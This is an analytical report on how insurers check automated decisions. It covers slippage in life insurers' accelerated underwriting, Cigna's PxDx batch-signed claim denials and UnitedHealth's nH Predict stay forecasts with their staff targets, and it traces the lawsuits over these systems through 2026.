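*Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) analysed Munich Re's data on more than 33,000 randomly checked people who applied to 30 US programmes from 2013 to 2023. The checks confirmed the accelerated class in 81% of cases. Estimated slippage was 12% from holdouts and 15% from audits. Of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use.

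Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus*, based on more than 37,000 checked policies, also puts slippage at about 15%. In that data, 1.8% of accelerated policies should have been declined or postponed, and these made up 40% of the slippage. Undisclosed tobacco users made up about another 20%. The two reinsurers may share some clients, so their studies may not be fully independent. But Klein and Li's figures came from insurers and are similar, which suggests that the reinsurers' commercial interest has not greatly inflated their estimates.

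### Why holdouts and audits find different errors

Holdouts appear to reveal more errors than audits but less slippage. In Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a follow-up to the same study, the original class was right in 77% of holdouts and 86% of audits.

Holdouts reveal many small errors because laboratory tests measure things, such as cholesterol, that distinguish one good risk class from the next. Holdouts are also better than medical records at identifying tobacco users, because insurers' laboratories routinely test for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, while many doctors do not record tobacco use or may not know about it. Underwriters more often find substance abuse or an undisclosed illness in medical records, and either can be a reason to decline an applicant.

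Errors that hurt the customer, in which full underwriting gave a better class, were also nine times as common in holdouts as in audits. These errors lower the slippage estimate. Munich Re explains that insurers usually design audits to look for reasons to worsen a decision. Swiss Re adds that a healthy person who gets a poor offer will probably buy from another insurer and never appear among issued policies. It therefore gives these cases less weight in its own estimate.

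Klein and Li found the opposite pattern, with slippage of 17% from holdouts and 9% from audits in 2022. However, only six insurers supplied audit results for that year, and each counted equally regardless of how many cases it had checked. Munich Re had far more cases and found higher slippage from audits even within the same programmes, so its result is more reliable.

Another weakness of holdouts is that applicants can refuse to be tested. A person who has lied about smoking may withdraw when asked for a urine sample. Seeman and Herzog cite an average withdrawal rate of 10% among holdouts, and Swiss Re has seen rates from 10% to well over 30%. Many people withdraw for innocent reasons. In Klein and Li's survey, about 13% of all eligible applicants withdrew, and most of them were not holdouts.

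The bias can still be large. Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 people, 20 of whom it ought to decline, and 100 people withdraw, including 10 of those 20. The insurer will find 10 declines in the remaining 900, or 1.1% instead of 2%. With Klein and Li's factor, declines would appear to contribute 5.6 points to slippage when they really contribute 10. The insurer has avoided ten bad risks, but it will underestimate how many similar people are among the applicants it did not hold out.

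Audits avoid this problem but have others. Insurers can more easily get records for people who visit doctors often, so the applicants they audit may be less risky than those who avoid doctors. Audits can also exaggerate slippage, because a doctor's file may mention a condition that blood and urine tests would have missed, in which case full underwriting would have made the same mistake as the algorithm.

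### What a small sample can miss

Since a few serious errors cause so much of the slippage, the number of cases an insurer checks is important. If an error is present in 2% of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of them is

0.98ⁿ

The smallest programme in Munich Re's study had 74 checked cases. A sample of that size would miss the error altogether 22% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a sample of 300.

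Estimating how common the error is takes many more cases. A sample of 300 should contain six such cases on average, but about 94% of samples will have between two and ten. With Klein and Li's factor of 600%, two cases would imply 3 points of slippage and ten would imply 17, although the true figure is 10. A sample of 3,000 narrows that range to roughly 8 to 12 points.

The precision of an audit depends almost entirely on the number of cases checked rather than the sampling fraction. A 4% sample gives 3,000 cases to an insurer with 75,000 eligible applications and 300 to one with 7,500. So a small insurer has to check a much larger share of its decisions to learn as much. In its paper on holdouts, Munich Re declines to recommend a percentage and suggests several hundred to 1,000 cases a year, but says small insurers may struggle to reach that number.

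Holt and Shubert (2024), in *Confusing the Matrix*, show how sample size can change a pricing decision. They invented the results of 300 audits, which gave slippage of 10.9%. To see how much of this could be luck, they used the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 300 cases at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the slippage. It does this 100,000 times, and the spread of the answers indicates the uncertainty. They then multiplied every count by ten and repeated the process with 3,000 cases.

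Suppose the insurer had assumed slippage of 8% when it set its prices. An estimate of 10.9% from 300 audits is close enough to 8% that the insurer could keep its assumption. If the same estimate came from 3,000 audits, the insurer would have to conclude that slippage is higher than it priced for.

The bootstrap cannot produce an error that is absent from the original sample. An insurer that has audited 74 people and found no declines will therefore get an estimate that is too low and looks too certain. Holt and Shubert suggest adding a few assumed errors based on industry data, or at least keeping the problem in mind. They also warn against pooling all years to get a larger sample. When they made the last of four years much worse, the combined figure rose only slightly. After changing its algorithm, an insurer may learn more from a few hundred new cases than from thousands of old ones.

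Results from even 1,000 cases can vary widely by chance. In *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes*, the reinsurer PartnerRe simulated groups of 1,000 men aged 50 with ten-year policies averaging $1 million. It counted the men in each group whom a typical accelerated programme would miss even though their laboratory results were bad enough for a decline. The median was 9, but a tenth of the simulations had 5 or fewer and a tenth had 13 or more. These missed declines would reduce a target profit margin of 5% to about 4% in a lucky group and 1% in an unlucky one.

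### Giving reviewers evidence the model lacked

Holdouts and audits can find serious errors because the underwriter has information the algorithm lacked. Someone who rereads only the original application can spot a misapplied rule but cannot detect that the applicant hid a smoking habit. That reviewer may also be prone to automation bias.

In a Munich Re study of more than 800 underwriting files from several insurers, underwriters assessed applicants with varying amounts of information, then saw their electronic health records. In accelerated programmes, the records changed the decision from an offer to a decline in 4% of cases and to a referral to an underwriter in 8%. They also helped good applicants by settling some cases that would otherwise have gone to an underwriter, which raised the share that could be decided without the traditional tests from 68% to 79%. In a smaller case study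 by RGA, the records led to a decline for 13 (8%) of 156 people whom accelerated underwriting had accepted.

These rates are higher than the roughly 2% of missed declines in the holdout data, partly because health records contain diagnoses that laboratory tests cannot reveal. Some of the extra declines may have been wrong, since neither figure is based on tracking which applicants died. Munich Re, which has an interest in the finding because it advises insurers on underwriting, concluded that the benefit of the records far outweighed their cost.

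Still, this is probably the most useful thing an insurer can do with its audits. Once it knows that the algorithm keeps missing conditions listed in health records, it can give the algorithm those records for every applicant. Doctors' statements take too long to arrive for this, but insurers can now get electronic records almost immediately. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 14 of 30 insurers planned to change their data sources, more than planned any other change.

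### Whether the checks worked

The checks found errors but corrected very few directly. If 10,000 people qualify to skip the tests and 200 of them should be declined, a 4% holdout sample will include about 8 of the 200. The insurer will issue policies to most of the other 192 unless it improves the algorithm. The possibility of a test may also make applicants more honest, which reinsurers call the sentinel effect. Seeman and Herzog give it as one reason slippage is lower in holdouts, but do not estimate its size.

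Insurers' improvements have not reduced slippage overall. Seeman and Herzog found that it rose over time, and that more programmes were getting worse than better. Swiss Re and Gen Re also report recent increases. According to Swiss Re, insurers have let a larger share of applicants skip the tests, and customers and agents have learned that applicants may not be tested. Programmes that accelerate more than half of eligible applicants have about twice the slippage of those that accelerate less than 40%. Slippage might have risen faster without the checks, but there is no comparison group to test this.

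The main reason for the checks is therefore pricing. An insurer that knows its slippage is 15% can charge for it, or decide it is worth paying for. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, argue that no single level is acceptable for every programme. If the aim is to sell more policies, slippage is like the cost of a sales promotion, and the insurer should compare the percentage with the profit on the extra business. If the aim is only to save on tests, it should compare the savings with the extra claims, both in dollars.

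They give the example of a 35-year-old man who does not use tobacco and buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years. If the algorithm puts him in the best risk class when he belongs in the standard one, the extra expected claims have a present value of $69. Skipping his medical tests could save the insurer at least that much, even though the decision was wrong. The savings are less likely to cover the losses for older people with larger policies. In PartnerRe's simulation of 50-year-old men, accepting applicants who should have been declined cost a median of $261,750 per 1,000 policies, or about $262 per policy, before counting any other errors.

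Of the 24 insurers that answered Gen Re's question about pricing in 2025, 21% did not include slippage in their prices. Regulators who responded to the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2022) expected insurers' reserves to include an additional margin for mortality, which insurers can reduce as they accumulate credible experience.

Customers get less from these checks than insurers do. The 8% of holdouts who deserved a better class received it only because the insurer happened to pick them. Customers who also deserved a better class but weren't picked were offered too high a price, and audits rarely find such cases. A customer whose policy is rescinded loses the cover, possibly when too ill to buy another policy.

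Nor have death claims yet confirmed the slippage estimates. The number of deaths in a group varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. For a 15% excess to be two standard deviations above the expected number, an insurer would need about

(2 / 0.15)² ≈ 178

expected deaths. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey had seen 14 deaths in its accelerated programme from 2019 to 2021, and another had received 8 claims. More recent sources do not report a breakthrough. In April 2026 PartnerRe wrote that the industry was still "many years away" from credible direct measurements, and in July Hu and Kocisak described claims experience as still emerging.

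The worst errors may show up first, in early claims. PartnerRe found that mortality among people who would normally be declined is highest, relative to other applicants, soon after they apply. By 2024, 38% of insurers were monitoring early claims, according to Gen Re (2024). The Society of Actuaries has asked insurers for data on policies in force between 2018 and 2024 for an industry mortality study. Some will find it hard to contribute useful data because, according to Swiss Re, they still struggle to identify which policies in their claims systems went through accelerated underwriting.

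## Cigna's PxDx: doctors signing denials in batches

Life insurers closely examine a few per cent of their automated decisions. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had a doctor sign every denial proposed by a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". But internal records suggest that the doctors spent about a second on each denial. If so, this was nominal review, in which a person signs a decision without examining it. Cigna disputes that account, and no court has yet settled the dispute.

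Most of what outsiders know comes from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Their reporters read company documents and interviewed former staff, some anonymously.

### How PxDx sorts claims

A doctor or laboratory that bills a US health insurer enters one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis that justified it. Cigna's PxDx software checks these codes for about 50 cheap procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels, that Cigna pays for only with certain diagnoses. For vitamin D tests, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes. If the bill has an accepted code, the software pays the claim; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says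 it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed the remaining claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer who helped create PxDx, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

Nobody can tell from mismatched codes alone whether the patient needed the test. The doctor may have entered a vague or incorrect code, or had a good reason for the test that Cigna's list leaves out.

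ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because of persistent bone pain. A blood test in 2021 confirmed it. A Cigna medical director signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

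Cigna adopted PxDx more than a decade ago to save money on small claims. In a conventional denial, a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx, and it later did so. Cigna estimated in a presentation that with the test it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A conventional review would probably have cost more than that. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but ProPublica's account of it includes no estimate of how many would be wrong.

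### What a doctor can check in 1.2 seconds

According to the company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

ProPublica also obtained figures for three medical directors in the first two months of that year. The table uses the average time for all three, although each may have been faster or slower.

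| | PxDx denials in two months | Hours at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| All medical directors | over 300,000 | 100 |
| First director | 121,000 | 40 |
| Second director | over 80,000 | 27 |
| Third director | over 63,000 | 21 |

The first director, who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied about 60,000 claims in one month. At the average speed, that would have taken 20 hours, or half a working week. If the total was close to 300,000, these three people signed nearly 90% of the denials.

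The average leaves room for few careful reviews. The doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, or five minutes on 0.4%, even if they had spent no time on the rest. Reading the procedure, the diagnosis and the relevant coverage policy takes much longer than a second. A doctor signing a batch of 50 might notice that the whole list looked odd, but could not check whether each diagnosis was missing from Cigna's accepted codes, let alone whether the patient had needed the test.

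More time would have helped the doctors little without more information. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender. A doctor who spent five minutes on the codes could have found a misapplied rule, but not a patient who needed the test for reasons missing from the bill. A life underwriter who rereads only the original application is limited in the same way.

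Reviewing each of the 300,000 denied claims for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. That is two months of full-time work for about 94 doctors, if each works 1,600 hours a year. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors and would be inefficient.

Cigna could have used the same 100 hours to check a random sample of 1,200 denials against the patients' records, at five minutes each. If 5% of all the denials were wrong, the error rate in the sample would usually have been between about 4% and 6%. Cigna would then have known how well its lists worked, which it could not learn from 300,000 signatures. But it would still have refused nearly all the claims without a doctor looking at them.

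The medical directors also had a reason to work fast, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica's 2023 report mentions no numerical target, but a doctor who stopped to request records would have looked slow. The report does not describe a similar scorecard for accuracy.

### Cigna's answer

Cigna says it designed PxDx to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. In *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments*, Cigna (2023) said that it runs the check after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. It added that most patients whose claims it denies pay nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them for the denied amount. A doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and the software will then approve payment.

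Cigna says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the claims it receives, which is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were 6% of the claims that went through PxDx, the system handled about 5 million claims in that time. If they were also less than 1% of all claims, Cigna received more than 30 million claims in those two months, or about ten a year for each of the 18 million people in its plans.

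Cigna also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It describes the system as simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna (2025) repeated the denial in its formal answer to a lawsuit. In computing, any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs is an algorithm, so the label fits PxDx. Nobody has shown, though, that PxDx is more sophisticated than a lookup table. That simplicity could reduce scrutiny, because an insurer that adopted the Federal Reserve's definition of a model, which leaves out simple fixed rules, might not list a system like PxDx in its model inventory.

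Cigna described the doctors' role most fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides. It said that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approve the denial if they agree that the service was unnecessary. Cigna argued that they can work efficiently because they rely on policies based on peer-reviewed research. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that evidence in the case would show this, but gave no other figure.

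Cigna has consistently objected to the reporting. It told ProPublica that the story was "biased and incomplete", but declined to answer detailed questions. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the plaintiffs had misunderstood how PxDx works. In the same motion, Cigna relies on the article for Muney's defence that the system let it cheaply identify claims "it had a right to deny". Cigna does not address his statement in the article that no doctor or nurse reviewed the cases.

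Two of Cigna's other points are harder to settle. It says it has no financial reason to deny claims, because the savings go to its clients. This is plausible where an employer pays for its staff's care and hires Cigna to run the plan, but less so where Cigna bears the cost. Muney was certain that PxDx had helped the company's profits. Cigna also says it based PxDx largely on processes used by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. ProPublica reported that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna says Medicare does refuse claims whose diagnosis code falls outside its coverage guidelines, and treats these refusals as administrative.

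### Whether doctors can approve the rule instead of the case

The best argument for signing in batches is that doctors have already made the medical judgment before a claim arrives. Ronald Hirsch, a physician who has worked as a medical necessity reviewer, makes this argument in RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. Insurers study the medical literature, decide which diagnoses justify a test and publish the list, so applying the list is clerical work. Hirsch compares it to payroll, saying that when he received a paycheck, he did not assume the chief executive had personally checked the amount.

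On this view, a doctor who rereads the codes will reach the same answer as the software, but more slowly. The software also treats patients with the same codes alike. Because a conventional review can cost more than the test, the practical alternative may be to pay every claim, including those for useless tests, and raise premiums to recover the money.

Hirsch also points out weaknesses in ProPublica's example. The article does not give the diagnosis code on van Terheyden's bill, so readers cannot tell whether Cigna applied its rule correctly. The outside reviewer justified the test partly by its result, which the doctor could not have known when ordering it.

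However, Hirsch's argument fits a coding check better than a medical decision. Cigna told patients that their tests were not medically necessary, and it admitted in its answer to the lawsuit that it used PxDx to determine medical necessity. The plaintiffs say that under their plans, a medical director was supposed to make such determinations. A doctor's signature adds nothing to a code check, but on a decision about what a patient needed, it should mean that a doctor considered that patient. An employee can compare a paycheck with the agreed salary, but a patient may take a letter signed by a doctor for a medical opinion and give up.

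The Maryland Insurance Administration, the state's regulator, told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with the state's requirement to evaluate cases objectively and flexibly. A former Cigna executive recalled that some people at the company thought the system might fall into a legal grey area, but the legal department approved it.

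A rule approved in advance also needs a way to correct its mistakes. Cigna relied on doctors to resubmit claims and on patients to appeal, yet it estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand unless someone resubmitted the claim with a different code. The plaintiffs put the appeal rate at about 0.2%, but Cigna pointed out that their source covered policies sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchange rather than employer plans like the plaintiffs'.

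Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, said insurers know that patients will often "grumble but still write a check" for a few hundred dollars. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the denials were right. Cigna has not said publicly how often a medical director overruled the software and paid a flagged claim. That figure would be the most direct evidence of whether the doctors' review changed anything.

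### What the court decided in March 2025

Two Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, four months after the article appeared, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reported. By June 2024 the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, had six named plaintiffs, who wanted to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. In the main ruling so far, the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, which is why the headlines about it differ. Bloomberg Government's was *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), and InsuranceNewsNet's was *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

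The ruling is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The order therefore does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or that Cigna broke the law.

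The judge did look at evidence on one question, whether PxDx had handled the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and that it had no such letters for these three. They offered no evidence to the contrary, and the judge concluded that PxDx had not handled their claims.

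| Legal claim | Dababneh and Abbas | Rentsch | Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of the denied benefits | dismissed | dismissed | dismissed |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | proceeds | proceeds | dismissed |
| Unfair competition under California law | proceeds | dismissed | dismissed |

The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because no plaintiff had identified a plan term that entitled them to the treatment. Cigna's published coverage policies did not count as plan terms because they are guidelines for handling claims. Randall Rentsch had also sued too late for two of his three claims. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend the dismissed claims, but they chose not to.

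The claim for breach of fiduciary duty concerns Cigna's obligation to follow the terms of the plans it administers. Cigna argued that it had done so, citing the plaintiffs' own allegation that doctors used PxDx to deny claims, and that the plans prescribed no particular method of review. The judge rejected this reading, even assuming that Cigna had wide discretion to interpret the plans. He held that a plan that requires a medical director's determination does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

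The unfair competition claim rests on a California law under which only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Taking the allegations as true, the judge wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". Federal law on employee benefits often overrides state law, but it makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. The judge applied the exception because California's rule limits what insurers and customers can agree to. For example, an insurer may not offer a lower premium in return for letting software make these decisions.

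The judge has interpreted the plans and the California law as ruling out nominal review, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that Cigna's doctors reviewed claims only nominally. They may soon have better evidence than a news article. According to both sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath. By then only Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs.

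The lawyers are sharing this evidence with a parallel case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*, which began in November 2023. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) records that in March 2024 Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case too. The lawyers were still gathering evidence for both cases in August 2026, and agreed to question Cigna's last corporate representative in mid-October. Under the schedule they proposed in California, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent all affected members, and the two sides would finish written arguments on that request in March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

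## Medicare Advantage and nH Predict: reviewers told to follow a forecast

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, uses far more people than Cigna did to decide when to stop paying for patients' care after a hospital stay. Nurses and therapists follow each patient, and a doctor examines any case that may end in a denial. But managers gave staff targets for staying close to the forecasts of a model called nH Predict, which predicts how long each patient will need care.

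Much of the evidence comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet. The series, which is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, draws on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

### How the forecast works

Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, and the insurers must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. An insurer therefore keeps more money when its members use less care. The savings can be large for people recovering from a stroke, a fall or surgery. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 in 2022 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home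 that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation). Thirty days of home visits cost about $1,907.

In July 2019, UnitedHealth's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, hired naviHealth to manage this care. UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020. It renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. NaviHealth also worked for other insurers, and by 2023 its clients covered more than 15 million people, about half of all Medicare Advantage members.

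A staff member enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses into nH Predict, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients, then estimates how many hours of therapy the patient will need and the date they will be ready to leave.

The forecast is an average, so patients who are sicker than others with the same profile will tend to need more time. The length of past stays depended on money as well as health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If insurers stopped paying for many past patients after 17 days, the software will treat 17 days as normal. NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy when STAT investigated.

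### From forecast to appeal

UnitedHealth Group described the process in a 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. A case manager (UnitedHealth uses the term "care coordinator"), usually a nurse or therapist, collects the nursing home's records and checks whether the patient still qualifies for care. The case manager may approve more days but may not refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a doctor who decides whether UnitedHealthcare will keep paying. The patient can appeal a refusal.

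Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020 and entered a nursing home on 3 August, with orders from her doctor to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. The software forecast a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the forecast end date, her family received notice that payment had ended, although staff still needed a hoist to move her. She appealed to the insurer, then to an outside contractor that reviews such disputes for Medicare, and lost both times. She stayed for nearly three months, and the bill reached almost $40,000. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for the denial and should pay in full.

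UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a planning aid and does not decide coverage. With a discharge date in mind, a case manager can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. UnitedHealth also says that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast.

However, the company acknowledges that case managers use the forecast to help set the next review date, though it says they make the final choice. STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to time reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date. The forecast can therefore influence when a patient first risks a denial, even if the doctor never looks at it.

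A doctor reviewed at least one case, that of Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder. In 2019 she received a forecast of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast in arguing that she no longer qualified. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Walter was in another insurer's plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case does not show what UnitedHealth's doctors do now.

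### Targets that tied staff to the forecast

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the forecasts, which it tightened to less than 1% in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Under the 2023 target, if the software forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. The 2023 total included patients who left early, for example because they went back to hospital, so their short stays could offset longer ones.

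One case manager had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one recent week. If the software forecasts 17 days for each of 27 patients, the total is 459 days, and the target allows fewer than five more. A single patient who needs an extra week would exceed that allowance unless others leave early.

A case manager could miss this target even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose individual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of

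8 × √27 ≈ 42 days

By chance alone, about 46% of such groups would exceed the target. Case managers would therefore often miss it because patients normally recover at different speeds, and the surest way to meet it would be to get patients out sooner.

Former case managers told STAT that supervisors watched these figures closely and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and used company-wide data. It said supervisors looked into why when someone missed the target, and that they did not apply it to individual patients' care.

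UnitedHealth says it did not base medical directors' pay on how many requests they approved or denied. But case managers decided which cases to refer and whether to argue for more time, so giving case managers a target could affect the outcome without any pressure on the medical directors. The target gave case managers a reason not to approve another week, even when they were free to do so.

Case managers who did argue for more time did not always succeed. In 2021 several complained internally that doctors had overruled them and cut off seriously ill patients, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

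Several former employees considered the forecasts useful and objected only to how managers applied them. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people prefer to recover at home. The Senate report cites research in which Medicare Advantage members used less care of this kind than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, so a shorter stay alone is not evidence of harm.

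### Denial rates at UnitedHealthcare

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The subcommittee's figures cover prior authorization for admission to a facility, but not later decisions to end a stay.

| UnitedHealthcare denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Requests in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
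| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 272,687 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 46,395 |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 8,393 |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% | 327,475 |

Denials rose from about 22,000 in 2019 to 74,500 in 2022 as naviHealth's role grew, but nH Predict cannot explain all of the increase. About 40% of the additional denials were for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 4.9% in 2021. However, Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. The Senate staff did not establish how far technology, rather than human discretion, caused the denials.

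The tool may still have affected some admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a case manager using nH Predict to determine the "optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealth told the Senate staff the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. But in its 2026 filing, the company said case managers had not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they had used it before then.

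UnitedHealthcare was also testing other software, and in 2021 a company committee learned that staff using one new model handled cases faster and denied more of them. According to the minutes, the extra denials were valid because reviewers had found evidence that the original review missed. That may be true, since software can help a reviewer find a relevant page in a long file, but it can also direct attention to reasons for denial. Independent doctors could determine which had happened by examining a sample of the additional denials.

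Lack of time is a less likely explanation here than at Cigna. NaviHealth has about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors. If each director works 1,600 hours a year, they have about 195,000 hours in total, or more than two and a half hours for each of the 74,500 denials. The directors also decide when to end stays, review cases they approve and work for other insurers. But even with ten times as many cases, they would have about 16 minutes per case.

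### The lawsuit

In November 2023 the families of two UnitedHealthcare members who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, in a case now called *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' freedom to depart from the forecast. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, it also alleges that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit".

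In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them instead. The court will therefore consider who made the decisions, not whether each patient needed more care, so the public may not learn how many denials were wrong even if the plaintiffs win.

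The main ruling since then is the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company designed it to achieve and how an internal AI board oversaw it. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code or underlying data. The order cites the rise in denials described in the Senate report as a reason to allow this discovery. It does not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

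By August 2026 the plaintiffs had not asked the court to let them represent other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given them until 14 September to submit expert evidence for that request. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs want compensation for the extra premiums members paid for clinician review they allegedly did not get. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs said it had raised this too late.

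### What appeals can prove

Even if patients win more than 90% of appeals, the share of all denials that are wrong could be far lower. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials and patients appeal 100 and win 80, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 80 (8%), if all 900 unappealed denials were right, to 980 (98%), if all 900 were wrong.

More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *v* of the appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between

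*a* × *v* and *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*)

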